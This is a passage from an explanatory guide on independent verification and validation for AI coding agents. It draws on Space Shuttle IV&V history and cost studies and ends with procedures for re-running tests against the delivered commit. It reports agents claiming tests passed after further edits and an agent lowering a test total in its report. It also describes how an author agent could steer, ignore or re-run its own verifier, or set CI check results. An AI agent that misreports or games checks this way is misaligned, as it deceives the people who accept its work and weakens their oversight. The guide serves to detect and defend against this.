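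In the modified form of independence, an organisation called the prime integrator manages the whole system and hires both the developers and the verifiers. The verifiers keep their own staff but report to the prime integrator, which is also responsible for delivering the product. IEEE still rates their financial independence as rigorous because they have a separate budget. The National Academies chapter is more critical, noting that the verifiers get their direction and funding from the same organisation as the developers.

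IEEE added the integrated form in 2004. Its verifiers review unfinished work alongside the developers, so the developers hear about problems sooner, but the verifiers lose some of their fresh viewpoint.

Internal verifiers already know the system, which saves time and money. But they may share the assumptions that caused the developers' errors, and the development group controls their budget. Embedded verifiers work even more closely with the developers and attend the same reviews. Their job is to check that the team follows its procedures, not to reassess the design or run independent tests. According to the National Academies chapter, any independence they have comes solely from their own diligence and integrity.

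The weaker forms of independence get findings to developers faster. The US Air Force told the reviewers that the further verifiers are from the daily work, the longer their findings take to reach the developers.

### The Space Shuttle's verifiers

For years IBM both wrote the Shuttle's main flight software and carried out its "independent" verification, with some checks by NASA's Johnson Space Center. After the 1986 Challenger accident, a review committee questioned this arrangement, and in 1988 NASA gave the verification work to another contractor, Intermetrics. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) examines how that worked.

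Verification had two layers. IBM wrote the primary software and Rockwell wrote the backup, and each had an internal verification team with separate management from its developers. Intermetrics, the outside layer, reported to NASA at the same level as IBM and Rockwell. This was the modified form of IV&V, with NASA as the prime integrator. A NASA board, the Shuttle Avionics Software Control Board, approved or rejected every software change. Intermetrics sent the board written risk assessments and attended its meetings.

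Accounts differ on who chose what the verifiers examined. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004), in *Defect evolution in a product line environment*, write that the verifiers independently decided which areas to analyse, how and when. The National Research Council found that the board controlled which functions they could investigate. Both accounts may be partly right. Intermetrics told the National Research Council that limited resources put whole categories of software out of scope, and that the verifiers used their own risk assessments to decide how deeply to study the rest. Zelkowitz and Rus also cover later years, after NASA moved management of the work to its IV&V Facility in 1997.

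The verifiers and developers had separate budgets, but the Shuttle programme paid for both. By 1992 the verification team had shrunk from 40 people covering 15 functions to 24 covering six, and the programme office planned to end the team's funding, mainly to save money. The National Research Council advised against it.

A near-failure in May 1992 suggests the harm this lack of independence could cause. The crew of the Shuttle Endeavour was trying to reach a satellite to repair it, but the software that calculated the necessary engine firings could not find a solution because it was comparing numbers stored at two different levels of precision. NASA nearly abandoned the rescue before it found a workaround.

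The board had earlier asked Intermetrics to look for mismatches of this kind, and Intermetrics built a tool that found more than 3,400 assignments mixing the two levels of precision in the primary software. To save money, NASA then restricted the detailed analysis to safety-critical functions, which left out the rendezvous routine. The National Research Council concluded that Intermetrics "may well have discovered" the error if it had been allowed to continue. That can't be confirmed, and Intermetrics regarded the work as systems engineering, separate from its IV&V role. A separate budget protects verifiers from the developer, but a customer who pays for both can still restrict their work, as NASA did here.

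Intermetrics rarely ran tests of its own. According to Zelkowitz and Rus, it mostly evaluated the results of the developers' testing. It studied every change within its scope at one of three depths:

- A limited analysis asked what the change would do, whether its requirements were right and how risky it was.
- A focused analysis also examined the code, and asked whether the developers' tests had shown the change to be correct and safe.
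- A comprehensive analysis added system-level tests and effects on hardware and crew procedures. Intermetrics reserved it for high-risk changes and some medium-risk ones.

The most likely reason Intermetrics relied on the developers' tests is cost. It told the reviewers that it lacked the resources to analyse every change comprehensively. NASA's laboratory for testing flight software cost about $24 million a year to run, more than seven times Intermetrics' contract, so duplicating it was not feasible. NASA also had other people to run tests, and it wanted Intermetrics to find safety problems involving several systems, which specialist teams might miss.

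Reading someone else's tests can reveal a missing case, but the reader has to trust that the reported results are genuine. That trust is riskier with a coding agent, and an ordinary software project has less need for it, because re-running its tests usually takes far fewer resources than running a Shuttle simulation.

### More independence for higher stakes

Under safety standards, verifiers should be more independent when the consequences of failure are worse. IEEE associates the classical form with software whose failure could cause deaths, the loss of a mission, or serious social or financial loss, and considers the modified form appropriate one level below that.

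DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The higher the level, the more verification objectives require independence, which means only that someone other than an item's author checks it, or that a tool does an equivalent check. IEC 61508, which covers industrial safety systems, instead varies how separate the checker must be from the author. For its functional safety assessment, an independent person may be enough at the lowest level, but the highest requires an independent organisation.

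A shop's software team might accept an agent's spelling corrections after re-running the tests, but require a separate verifier for any change to how the shop calculates tax.

### Translating the parameters to coding agents

IEEE wrote its parameters for organisations, so applying them to agents takes some interpretation. In the table below, "author" means the agent that wrote the code.

| Parameter | In IV&V | With coding agents | How a team can lose it |
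|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | People who did not build the software form their own view of the problem and use their own tools | The verifier reads the original request in a fresh context, works out the expected results itself and possibly uses a different model | The verifier starts from the author's summary, or runs only the author's tests |
| Managerial | A separate organisation chooses what to examine and reports without the developer's approval | The verifier picks its own checks and sends its findings straight to the accepter | The author writes the verifier's instructions, or passes on only the findings it agrees with |
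| Financial | Someone other than the developer controls the budget | The user or an outside program reserves model usage and machine time for checking, which the author can neither spend nor cut short | Both agents draw on one allowance, or the author can stop the check |

A fresh context is a new conversation that contains none of the author's messages. The verifier should read the request and decide what correct behaviour would be before it sees the author's code or report. The National Research Council warned that once someone proposes a solution, it tends to bias all further thinking about the problem. This is hard to prevent among people, because they talk to each other, but a team can leave the author's explanation out of what it gives an agent.

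A verifier's tools can also make it less independent. If the author can edit the settings that control which tests the test program skips, a verifier that uses those settings may repeat the author's mistake. A team can test a shared tool by giving it code with a known error and confirming that it reports a failure. This would also expose some of the vacuous checks that Bhardwaj and colleagues found.

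Managerial independence includes knowing what there is to check. NASA's IV&V Facility couldn't assess projects that were missing from its list, and a verifier that learns about changes only from their author can't check the ones the author leaves out. The verifier should therefore get its list of commits from the version-control system. It also needs to set its own priorities. NASA's software engineering handbook calls the verifier's own review of the system's risks a key aspect of independence. For the shop, that review might make checking mixed baskets a higher priority than checking the colour of the checkout button.

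A checking budget limits the verifier's model usage, machine time and number of steps. If the budget runs out, the accepter should see "check incomplete", not a pass.

### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

The basic reasons for independence apply to agents as much as to people, because an agent that controls what the verifier sees can also pass on its own misreading without meaning to deceive.

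Human verifiers face pressures that agents don't. IEEE warns that pressure from colleagues can make internal verifiers test less aggressively. The National Research Council was concerned that the Shuttle programme's emphasis on consensus could stifle individual judgement, although it found no case where this had happened. Separate companies and management chains exist partly to shield people from these pressures. They matter less for agents, which have no careers to protect, no loyalty to an employer and no colleagues to disappoint. A verifier can run on the same computer as the agent that did the work if that agent has no permission to change the verifier's instructions, tools or results.

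But the people who run the agents still have deadlines. A team that pays for both the author and the verifier can shorten the checks when a release is late, much as the Shuttle programme did, even if the author doesn't control the budget. For high-stakes software, someone outside the delivery team should set the minimum level of checking.

An agent with a fresh context avoids the author's assumptions, but it also lacks the experience of the system that human verifiers have. IBM estimated that new employees needed at least two years to understand the Shuttle's flight software, and the Intermetrics staff had worked with Shuttle systems for 6.7 years on average. According to Zelkowitz and Rus, the Intermetrics staff also kept their own record of unresolved issues from one release to the next. A team can give the agent some of this history by keeping a log of past defects that the verifier can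 read and the author can't edit.

The Air Force believed that the mere presence of a capable IV&V team gave developers an incentive to work carefully. This may not be true of AI coding agents, because an agent that has no memory of earlier tasks cannot learn from a past rejection unless someone tells it about the rejection or trains it on the result.

With agents, the author and the verifier can also be copies of the same model, a problem IV&V never had to deal with. When IEEE describes checking software against a separately built version, it assumes that two independent sources are unlikely to make similar errors. Two copies of one model may well make similar errors, even in separate conversations, because a fresh context removes what the author wrote during the task but not what both copies learned in training. This is the reason to consider using a different model as the verifier, although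 different models can share errors too.

A team can now also run an AI verifier on every commit, several times if it likes, whereas Intermetrics had to ration its attention. But repeated checks help less than they appear to if they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier catches 70 of 100 wrong submissions. If its misses were pure chance, only about three submissions would get past three runs. If 20 of the 30 misses come from a misreading that every run shares, at least 20 will still get past.

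Running a verifier several times can also increase false rejections. If one objection is enough to reject a submission, and each run independently objects to 10% of correct work, three runs will reject about 27% of it.

### A verifier launched by the author

Many coding agents can launch subagents, so an easy way to add a verifier is to tell the agent doing the task to launch one to check its work before it finishes. This setup can look like independent verification while meeting few of the conditions for independence.

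Suppose the author in the shop example misreads the request and launches a second agent with the instruction, "Check that any order containing a book is taxed at 5%." The second agent tries a book and a lamp, gets $1.50 and confirms that the code is correct. The second agent has a fresh context, but its instructions contain the author's misreading.

If the second agent objects, it tells only the author. The author may decide the objection is mistaken, leave it out of the work report, or launch more agents until one approves. The author may also have used most of the session's budget before the check began. The accepter sees only the line "independently verified", which is another completion claim.

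This is arguably weaker than embedded verification, because a subagent of this kind sees what the author points it to and reports only to the author. An embedded verifier sits in on the team's reviews and can at least take a concern to someone else.

A second agent can still be useful because it may notice a typing error or an untested case that the author overlooked, which the author can then fix before submitting. But better work does not guarantee a more accurate report. In Smyth and colleagues' experiment, requiring subagents did not make reports more honest, although those subagents were helping with the work, not checking it.

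Control of the check matters more than which agent starts it. The author could safely trigger a verifier if the harness gave the verifier fixed instructions, the user's original request and the delivered commit, ran the check on a separate budget, and sent the full result to the accepter. The author could still skip the check or change the code afterwards, so the accepter should refuse any commit without a verdict on that exact commit.

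## What independent verification has caught in software projects, and what it cost

Researchers have rarely measured whether independent verification improves software. NASA funded two studies that compared projects with and without it, and their results conflict. Much of the other evidence comes from the Space Shuttle program, whose records show what the verifiers found but not what would have happened without them.

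### Two comparisons

The first comparison took place at NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, which studied projects to build ground software for satellite operations. An average project took about 16 months and eight staff-years, and produced 57,000 lines of new code. Page's *Methodology Evaluation* compared two projects that had independent verifiers with two similar projects from about two years earlier that had none. Its data run to November 1981.

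The verifiers and developers worked in different parts of the same company, Computer Sciences Corporation. This is close to what IEEE calls internal IV&V, so the results may not apply to verifiers from a separate organisation. The verifiers reviewed the requirements and design, ran their own system tests and reported every problem they found, but fixed none of them. Their work took 16% to 18% as much effort as the development.

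The share of recorded errors that were requirements errors, such as ambiguous or misread requirements, was 84% to 90% lower in the verified projects. The laboratory only began recording errors when coding started, so this means that fewer requirements errors survived into the code, not that people made fewer of them. Page had expected this, because the verifiers were supposed to catch such errors during design.

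Little else improved. Page had hoped that verification would halve the share of errors found after the start of acceptance testing, when the customer tries out the finished software. The share was 15.6% and 17.5% in the verified projects, compared with 18.2% and 23.0% in the earlier ones. Design errors involving several components were no less common. Once in operation, both verified projects had more errors per thousand lines of code than the average for this kind of software.

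The verified projects also took about 85% more effort per line in total than the two earlier ones. Page had estimated that dealing with the verifiers would add about 10% to the developers' work, but development alone took 2.2 staff-months per thousand lines, about 30% above the average of 1.7. He blamed this partly on the time spent dealing with the verifiers and partly on other, unspecified problems.

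That 85% probably overstates the extra effort verification takes, because the two earlier projects seem to have taken unusually little effort. Adding the verifiers' work to the 2.2 staff-months gives about 2.6. If the 85% refers to that total, the earlier projects took about 1.4 staff-months per thousand lines, well below the average. The verified projects took about 50% more effort than the average project.

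Page thought inexperience explained some of the poor results. The laboratory had never used independent verifiers and made many mistakes. In his experience, a new method tends to work properly only on the third attempt. The developers also had strained relations with the people who wrote the requirements, ran the acceptance tests and scheduled computer time. The verifiers became one more group to argue with, and the manager of both teams had twice as many complaints to settle. A later paper on the same projects, *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, likewise concludes that verification helped neither the process nor the product.

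The second comparison, at Virginia Tech in autumn 1995, was more favourable. *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999) explains that NASA's Langley Research Center paid for the study to evaluate a verification method developed by the US Army. Two groups built a software product from the same requirements, but only one had independent verifiers. The researchers recorded when each group found its errors and how long it took to remove them.

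*Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) reports that the group with verifiers found errors a full phase earlier, for example during design instead of coding, and needed about half the effort to remove them. The group's product was also substantially more robust in a test of whether it operated correctly. Its documentation was much better too, which Arthur and Nance attribute to the verifiers' insistence that the developers deal with every problem they raised.

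| | Page | Arthur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two verified projects and two earlier ones | Two groups with the same requirements |
| Setting | Software for real satellites | A university study |
| When errors came to light | Slightly earlier | About one phase earlier |
| Effort to fix errors | Late fixes still cost far more than early ones | About half as much per error |
| Quality of the product | More errors in use than average | More robust in a test |

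Page's results on the effort to fix errors conflict less with those of Arthur and colleagues than they appear to. Page measured the relative effort of late fixes by dividing their share of the total repair effort by their share of all errors. If verification had halved the effort of every repair, both shares would have stayed the same, so his measure could have missed the kind of reduction that Arthur and colleagues found.

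The results on quality conflict, and neither study was large enough to settle the matter. Page's four projects built different products in different years, so verification was not the only difference between them. The Virginia Tech groups had the same task, but only one group had verifiers and only one did not, so the group with verifiers may have had better programmers. A statistical test can confirm that the two groups' errors differed, but not that the verifiers caused the difference. *A Study and Project-Based Evaluation of the Software Engineering Evaluation System (SEES)* (1997) describes the Virginia Tech study as a quasi-experiment and a trial run for a more expensive true experiment.

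Halving the effort per error makes a project cheaper only if the saving exceeds what the verifiers cost, including the time developers spend answering them. In Page's projects, that time may have cost more than the verifiers themselves.

### What the Shuttle's verifiers found

In 1992, NASA was spending $3.2 million a year on independent verification of the Shuttle's flight software, out of about $100 million for developing and checking it. The National Research Council advised NASA not to end this work, but it had to judge only whether the Shuttle still needed the verification, not how well Intermetrics, the company doing it, was performing.

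The National Research Council's *Independent Verification and Validation for Space Shuttle Flight Software* (1992) credits the verifiers with writing or prompting 37 error reports in about four years. Twelve concerned severity 1 errors, which could destroy the Shuttle or kill its crew. One could have shut down all the main engines. Three others could have caused the loss of the Shuttle and crew if the astronauts had needed the backup software while aborting a launch.

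These four errors all arose between the primary and backup software, which came from different companies. Each company had reason to concentrate on its own part. Similar errors could arise when two coding agents work on different parts of a program.

The severity ratings do not account for how likely an error is to cause harm. The council doubted that anyone could estimate this risk accurately, so it based its argument on the size of the possible loss. The Shuttle Endeavour, built to replace Challenger, had cost about $2 billion. Even if only the vehicle's price is counted, a $3.2 million programme would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of losing a Shuttle by 0.16 percentage points. The council considered the cost clearly justified, and NASA decided to keep the verifiers permanently.

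Zelkowitz and Rus followed the verifiers' work for longer. Between 1988 and mid-1999, the verifiers raised 777 issues. Most were minor, such as documentation errors or poor programming style. Of the 164 that could affect safety, the mission or the crew's use of the software, 80 led to an actual or proposed change. Another 64 turned out not to be defects, and the other 20 were requests for the developers to clarify or extend their tests.

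The 64 issues that were not defects resemble false rejections, since someone had to investigate each one. A few were still useful because they revealed unclear documentation, even though the code was right. A team would miss this benefit if it counted every objection that didn't lead to a code change as waste.

At $3.2 million a year, eleven years of verification would have cost about $35 million, or roughly $440,000 for each of the 80 issues. Zelkowitz and Rus judged that 13 of the issues could have endangered a mission, and dividing the total among only those gives about $2.7 million each. The real figures are probably higher, because the team was larger in its first years. This is more than a business would pay to find an error in a shopping website, but little compared with the price of a Shuttle.

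Serious errors also became rarer after the verifiers arrived. Software that NASA released before 1988 had 14 known severity 1 errors, nine of which flew on missions. Software released later had three, one of which flew, in code that never ran. Zelkowitz and Rus see this as evidence that verification worked.

Other changes could explain part of the decline. The first versions were new, whereas each release after 1988 changed only about 6% of the core code on average. Errors in the older releases had also had more time to come to light by 1999. Zelkowitz and Rus accept that other process improvements may have helped developers find errors earlier, and they could not say how much money was saved.

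### The software for launch day

The benefit of starting early is clearest in a smaller Shuttle project, a system for updating the flight software's settings on launch day. *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness* (Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues, 1997) counts 695 errors in nine components, based on 100 of the verifiers' reports.

For five components, the verifiers could review the requirements and design documents as the developers wrote them. Of the errors the verifiers found in these components, they found 88% before coding started. For the other four components, some or all of the early documents were missing, and that share was only 25%.

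Verifiers naturally find errors earlier when they have something to read earlier. The comparison still shows that they could catch many errors from documents alone, before there was any code to test. It does not show that those errors would otherwise have survived, because the developers might have found some of them a week later.

Neal and colleagues also found it encouraging that the verifiers reported only 18 errors during integration and system testing, and concluded that verification had already removed most of the hidden errors. That may be right, but the verifiers would also have reported few errors if they had missed most of those that remained. The data include neither the errors that the developers found nor any that appeared once the system was in use, so they don't show which explanation is correct.

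### Why a count of issues is not a catch rate

All the Shuttle figures have the same problem. Calculating the share of defects caught requires knowing the total number of defects, which nobody knows because undiscovered defects aren't recorded.

The number of defects a verifier reports doesn't show what share of the software's defects it caught. A verifier that reports 40 defects caught 80% of them if the software had 50, but only 10% if it had 400.

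In ten Shuttle releases, the verifiers raised 51 issues of the three highest severities, while the developers of the primary software recorded 1,095 defects themselves. The verifiers therefore contributed less than 5% of the combined total. This share is not their catch rate, because some of the 51 issues were not defects, the two counts cover somewhat different software and severities, and neither includes the defects that everyone missed. The developers also usually had the first chance to find an error, so the verifiers were mostly looking for what was left.

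The verifiers found more problems relative to the developers late in the project. They raised 24 issues during requirements and development, when the developers recorded 886 defects. After release, with about a year of checks left before the software flew, they raised 27 and the developers recorded 209. An independent check may therefore add more once the easy errors are gone, even though each error costs more to fix by then.

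A rise or fall in the number of reported defects is equally hard to interpret. More reports could mean that the verifier has improved or that the code has got worse. In an example from Page, a verified project and an earlier one both had 1.4 errors per thousand lines during acceptance testing. But the verified project had more errors before acceptance testing, at 10.6 per thousand lines compared with 7.9, and it also went on to have more errors in use.

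The National Research Council warned against treating a fall in the number of errors detected as evidence that the Shuttle's software was safe, because one error can be enough to destroy a Shuttle.

To know the total number of defects to be found, Smyth et al. and Bhardwaj et al. planted known defects and counted how many the verifier found. The total covers only the planted defects, and a verifier can find a much smaller share of other kinds.

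Another way is to have two verifiers search the same code separately and see how much their findings overlap. If they find n₁ and n₂ defects, with m in common, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose one verifier finds 30 defects, another finds 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The second verifier found a third of the first one's defects. If it catches the same share of all defects, its 20 finds are a third of the total, so the code had about 60. Together the verifiers found 40, which leaves about 20 undiscovered.

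The estimate depends on the two searches being independent, and searches by two copies of one AI model may not be. If the searches had 15 defects in common instead of 10, the formula would give an estimated total of 40, with only five not yet found, regardless of how many hard defects both searches had missed.

### What a late defect is assumed to cost

Supporters of independent verification often claim that it saves more than it costs. Its direct cost is fairly easy to estimate, although the estimates vary. Arthur and Nance cite an estimate by Robert Lewis, who wrote a book on IV&V, that it adds 10% to 18% to the cost of development, and that the share falls towards 10% on larger projects. The cost of the verifiers in Page's study was within that range, and the cost for the Shuttle was far below it, at about 3%. In *An approach to Return on Investment (ROI) for Independent Verification and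 Validation*, Hunt (2012) expects verification to cost at least as much as a project's own testing, which he puts at 30% of development.

The saving is much harder to estimate, because it depends on what would have happened without independent verification. If a verifier finds a defect during design, the saving is the cost of fixing it later minus the cost of fixing it now. Calculating this requires assuming when someone else would have found the defect and how much more it would have cost to fix by then.

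Neal and colleagues take their costs from Barry Boehm's estimates for large projects. In these estimates, an error that costs 1 unit to fix while writing the requirements costs 5 in preliminary design, 10 in detailed design, 20 in coding, 40 in integration testing and 100 once the software is in use. GAO, the US government's audit office, cites an industry study in which errors cost over 7 times as much to correct once software was in operation, while NASA's IV&V Facility has used a multiplier of 200.

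Page's data support the general idea that errors found later take more effort to fix. In his four projects, an error found in operation took 7 to 11 times as much effort to correct as one found during coding. The ratio from Boehm's numbers is only 5 for the same two stages. But Page was comparing different errors, and those that survive until the software is in use may be ones that would have taken a lot of work to fix at any stage. Catching such an error early might save much less effort than the ratio suggests.

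The other assumption, about when someone else would have found the error, matters at least as much. In Neal and colleagues' data, the verifiers found 170 errors in the five components with early documents. Using Boehm's cost figures, fixing them all in the phases where they were found would cost 1,275 units in total. The table compares this with the cost of fixing them if all 170 had been found later.

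| If the developers had found all the errors in | Cost without verifiers | Cost with verifiers | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3,400 | 1,275 | 2,125 |
| Integration testing | 6,800 | 1,275 | 5,525 |
| Operation | 17,000 | 1,275 | 15,725 |

The errors and prices are the same in every row, yet the largest saving is more than seven times the smallest. No row includes the cost of the verifiers, because Neal and colleagues did not have that figure. They concluded that verification had reduced the project's overall cost, but acknowledged that the savings came from earlier studies, not their own data.

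According to Hunt, most studies of the return on verification assume, as in the last row, that every defect the verifiers found would otherwise have reached users. This is the most favourable assumption possible for verification, because it implies that the developers' own tests would have caught none of those defects.

Hunt uses a simple calculation to show when verification breaks even. He supposes that verification costs 30% as much as development, so verifying 1,000 lines costs as much as writing 300. He also supposes that fixing a defect early costs as much as writing one line, and that fixing it in live use costs 100 times that. Catching three defects early per 1,000 lines would then cover the cost of verification. Since he expects developers to deliver 7 to 10 defects per 1,000 lines, verification looks like a good investment.

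With a multiplier of 10, however, the break-even point rises to 30 defects per 1,000 lines and verification loses money. Hunt's own rule of thumb uses a multiplier of 10 for defects found in testing, so the conclusion depends on whether testing would have caught these defects. The conclusion also assumes that the verifiers find every defect, which no evidence supports.

In a 1981 study, Radatz estimated that verification saves much more when it starts early. As Arthur and Nance report the estimates, verification recovers 20% to 28% of its cost if it begins at the coding phase and 92% to 180% if it begins with the requirements. On a project where verification adds 15% to the cost of development, starting at the coding phase would leave a net cost of about 11% to 12% of development cost. Starting with the requirements would lead to anything from a net cost of about 1% to a net saving of 12%.

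By Radatz's estimates, verification recovers its cost only if it starts early, and even then not at the low end of the range. People sometimes cite his figures as proof that verification pays for itself, but like the other savings, they depend on a judgement about what the defects would have cost if nobody had caught them early.

Different assumptions explain much of the spread in published returns on independent verification. Hunt quotes a 2008 NASA review that found returns of 1.5 to 12 times the investment but no common method for calculating them. Returns varied even between case studies that used the same method. Zelkowitz and Rus cite one NASA case study for a return of 1.3 to 1.8. A presentation that Hunt quotes cites what appears to be the same study to support a range of 2 to 10.

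### The claim of 83 to 1

NASA's IV&V Facility reported a return of 83 to 1 on its work. It spent $19 million on verification in 2006 and claimed to have reduced the risk of rework by about $1.6 billion that year.

The facility started with 2,239 serious issues that its verifiers had found. It weighted each issue by how much more it would have cost to fix in the field than in the phase where they found it. Issues found in the requirements got a weight of 200, and issues found in later phases got lower weights. The weights totaled 186,505, an average of about 83 per issue.

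This number is an average of the assumed multipliers, so it would be the same whether verification had cost $19 million or $19 billion. A return on investment compares money saved with money spent, but this calculation leaves out the cost of both finding and fixing defects.

The 83-to-1 return is right only if fixing a defect early costs as much as finding it. If an early fix costs u dollars, fixing the defects in the field would have cost 186,505 × u. For that to equal 83 times the $19 million budget, u would have to be about $8,500, which is also the budget divided by the number of issues, or the average cost of finding one. If a typical early fix cost $850, the return would be about 8 to 1.

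The $19 million budget also covered only one year, while the issues had built up over several years, some of them possibly since 1993. Dividing the budget by the number of issues therefore understates the cost of finding each one.

The result depends just as much on when someone else would have found the defects. Requirements issues account for 85% of the total weight. If the developers would otherwise have caught them in the design phase, their multiplier would fall from 200 to about 5. If every issue would have surfaced one phase later, the overall ratio would fall below 3 to 1.

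The facility's work may still have been a good investment, and a return of 3 to 1 would be excellent. But the published figure depends more on the weights than on how well the verifiers did.

Many of the people who produced the favourable estimates also had an interest in the answer. McCaugherty worked for Intermetrics, the company whose verification the launch-day study evaluated. Later authors took Radatz's estimates from Wallace and Fujii's *Software Verification and Validation* (1989), which concludes that the benefits of early detection outweigh the cost. Fujii was a manager at Logicon, an IV&V contractor, and later sat on the committee that advised NASA to keep the Shuttle's verifiers. These ties are a reason to give more weight to measured costs than to estimated savings, but they do not make the conclusions wrong. Page's employer supplied the verifiers in his study, and he still reported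 that they were a poor investment.

### When verification paid

The evidence is strongest for starting verification early. In Page's projects, only requirements errors clearly fell, and the Virginia Tech verifiers helped their group find errors a phase sooner. Radatz's estimates also support this. An early check can also stop a misunderstanding before the developers build on it. In the shop example, asking how to tax a mixed basket takes a minute before anyone writes code, but correcting a wrong guess later could mean changing the code, the tests and several months of invoices.

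Larger projects seem to benefit more, though the evidence is mostly expert judgement. Page's projects averaged eight staff-years, and he expected verification to become cost-effective at 10 to 12. Part of the reason may be that verifiers have to learn a system before they can criticise it, and the effort of learning it does not grow in proportion to the amount of code. Lewis's estimate that verification takes a smaller share of the budget on large projects fits this explanation.

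Whether independent verification is worthwhile can depend more on the consequences of failure than on the project's size. Page thought it would be justified on projects as small as five or six staff-years if the software ran on board a spacecraft, where reliability mattered more. For the Shuttle, even a small reduction in the chance of an accident was worth the expense, and nobody had to show that verification made development cheaper. Lewis recommended IV&V where finding errors through live use would cost more than the verification.

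Most tasks that people give to coding agents are far smaller than any of these projects, and an AI verifier costs far less than a team of engineers, so the break-even sizes do not apply to them. But developers may still lose time dealing with the verifier's objections. Page budgeted fairly accurately for his verifiers' work, but the developers slowed down three times as much as he had estimated. A team that budgets only for an AI verifier's model usage could make the same mistake if people have to investigate every objection it raises.

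## Re-running the checks and tying results to the delivered code

The simplest check that doesn't rely on the agent's own report is to run the project's tests again. A clean re-run does this on the delivered commit, in a fresh environment that the agent does not control. It requires no judgement about the code, so a script can do it for every submission.

A clean re-run catches what may be the most common false claim about tests, in which the agent runs them, keeps editing, and then reports that they passed. *Tests bestanden?* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two audits of agents' claims that tests had passed. In the first, a team compared 357 claims from 150 of its own Claude Code sessions with the session logs. It found a matching test run for 178 claims and none for 80, while 5 claims contradicted the log. The team could not settle most of the rest from the logs. It examined 36 of the claims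 without a matching run and found that in 32 of them the agent had run the tests and then gone on editing.

In the second audit, the developer Vinzenz Eiberger checked 101 claims from his own sessions. He found 35 that were false when the agent made them, 34 of them because the test run was out of date. The two audits cover only one team and one developer, and AI subagents classified Eiberger's claims, so neither audit gives a general rate. In both, the usual problem was that the agent changed the code after a real test run.

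### The procedure

1. Fix the commit hash. This is an identifier that the version-control system computes from the commit's contents, so any later edit produces a different hash. The script takes it from the pull request, not from the agent's report. This exposes tests that ran before the last edit, and work that the agent pushed to the wrong branch.
2. Fetch that commit into a fresh environment, such as a new virtual machine. It contains none of the agent's uncommitted files or earlier builds. This exposes a pass that depended on a file the agent never committed, or on a stale build, where the tests used a program compiled before the latest edits.
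3. Restore the test files and build configuration from a trusted copy, usually the main branch as it was before the agent's change. This exposes tests that the agent deleted, weakened or marked to be skipped. The agent's new tests can run as well, but they should not replace the old ones.
4. Install the pinned dependencies, meaning the exact versions of outside software that the project specifies. This exposes a pass that depended on whatever the agent's machine had installed.
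5. Run the full set of checks with a fixed command. This exposes a report of "all tests pass" after the agent ran only one file or a filtered selection.
6. Count the tests that ran, and compare the number with the main branch. This exposes empty runs and skipped tests. Cornelißen also suggests looking at the duration, since 3,000 tests that finish in two seconds are suspicious.
7. Store the result, with the commit hash, where the agent can't write. The accepter can then compare the agent's report with what happened. GitHub deletes its own data on checks after a little over 400 days, so a team that needs the evidence for longer has to copy it.

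The full command usually has to include more than the tests. *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact* (Holloran, 2026) describes five months of running coding agents whose work passed on their own machines and then failed in continuous integration (CI). In one run, 2 of 7 pull requests failed a check for duplicated code that the agents' usual command left out. In another project, the tests passed but the production build failed because it moved files and broke a reference between them. Holloran now has agents run exactly the commands that the CI server runs.

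The script also has to read the result correctly. When a test program finishes, it returns an exit code, which is zero if the tests passed. Agents often send the output through a second program that shows only the last few lines. The shell then normally returns the second program's exit code, which is zero even if the tests failed. In the team's audit, 73% of 2,084 test runs went through such a program. Many of those runs will have passed, but their exit codes aren't evidence that they did.

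Restoring files from a trusted copy can hide an error. Two of Holloran's agents renamed a job while reorganising the file that defines the project's continuous integration, and both reported that the tests passed. Some of the project's tests read this file and looked for certain job names, so they failed on the delivered version. If a re-run had restored the old file first, those tests would have passed. The trusted settings should therefore control how the re-run works without overwriting files that the task was meant to change. Someone has to review changes to tests and build settings separately.

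Other developers' changes can also make a pass on the agent's branch out of date. Suppose the shop's agent adds the reduced rate for books while another developer switches all prices from dollars to cents. Each change passes its tests alone, but the two together may produce the wrong tax. The script should merge the delivered commit into the current main branch, test the combination and record both hashes.

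Agents can also start from the wrong version of the code. In one of Jarmak's systems, the controlling program gave several agents the wrong starting commit. Jarmak added a check that looks at the repository instead of asking the agent. If the commit is right, work continues. If the commit is wrong and the workspace is empty, the check rebuilds the workspace. If the workspace contains work that can't safely be moved, the check stops with an error.

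### Who can alter the evidence

Whoever decides whether to accept the work might see evidence the agent pasted into its report, the result of a check run inside the agent's tool, or a result from a separate service.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Who can alter it | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output pasted into the report | The agent | The agent | Discouraging careless summaries |
| A check triggered by a hook | The agent's tool, usually on the same machine | The user, and the agent if it can edit the hook, its script or the tests | Making the agent fix failures before it stops |
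| A check run by a separate service | The service | Anyone who can change its settings or write its results | Deciding whether to accept |

Holloran requires agents to paste the test program's summary line, such as "Tests 3933 passed (3933)". An agent that has only skimmed the output has to go back and find the line, and Holloran can compare it with the server's log in five seconds. This requirement doesn't stop an agent from inventing or adjusting the numbers. Cornelißen cites a user's complaint that Claude Code reported 4,966 of 4,966 values as passing, when the real result was 4,985 of 4,992 and the agent had lowered the total.

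Agentic Software Engineering's *Verify* recommends pasted evidence partly because reading it is quicker than repeating the check. That is a good reason if a person would have to repeat the check by hand, but a much weaker one if a server can repeat it unattended.

A hook is a command that the agent's tool runs automatically at a set point. A stop hook, for example, runs the tests whenever the agent tries to finish and makes it continue if they fail. This is more reliable than an instruction in the prompt because it doesn't depend on the model to run the check. But the hook runs the tests in the agent's working folder, with its uncommitted files and local software, and the agent may commit something different afterwards.

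An agent may still be able to alter a separate service's results. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, anyone with write permission to a repository can set the result of any status check, including an agent working through such an account. Some repositories also skip the checks if the commit message contains a certain line, and the agent usually writes that message. A team can reduce these risks by having the agent push to a fork, so that it needs no write access to the main repository.

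### Signed records of building and testing

If a check's result passes through several systems before it reaches the accepter, any of them could change it or attach it to the wrong code. To guard against this, the service digitally signs its record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the secret key's holder signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. A signed record of how someone built or tested software is called an attestation.

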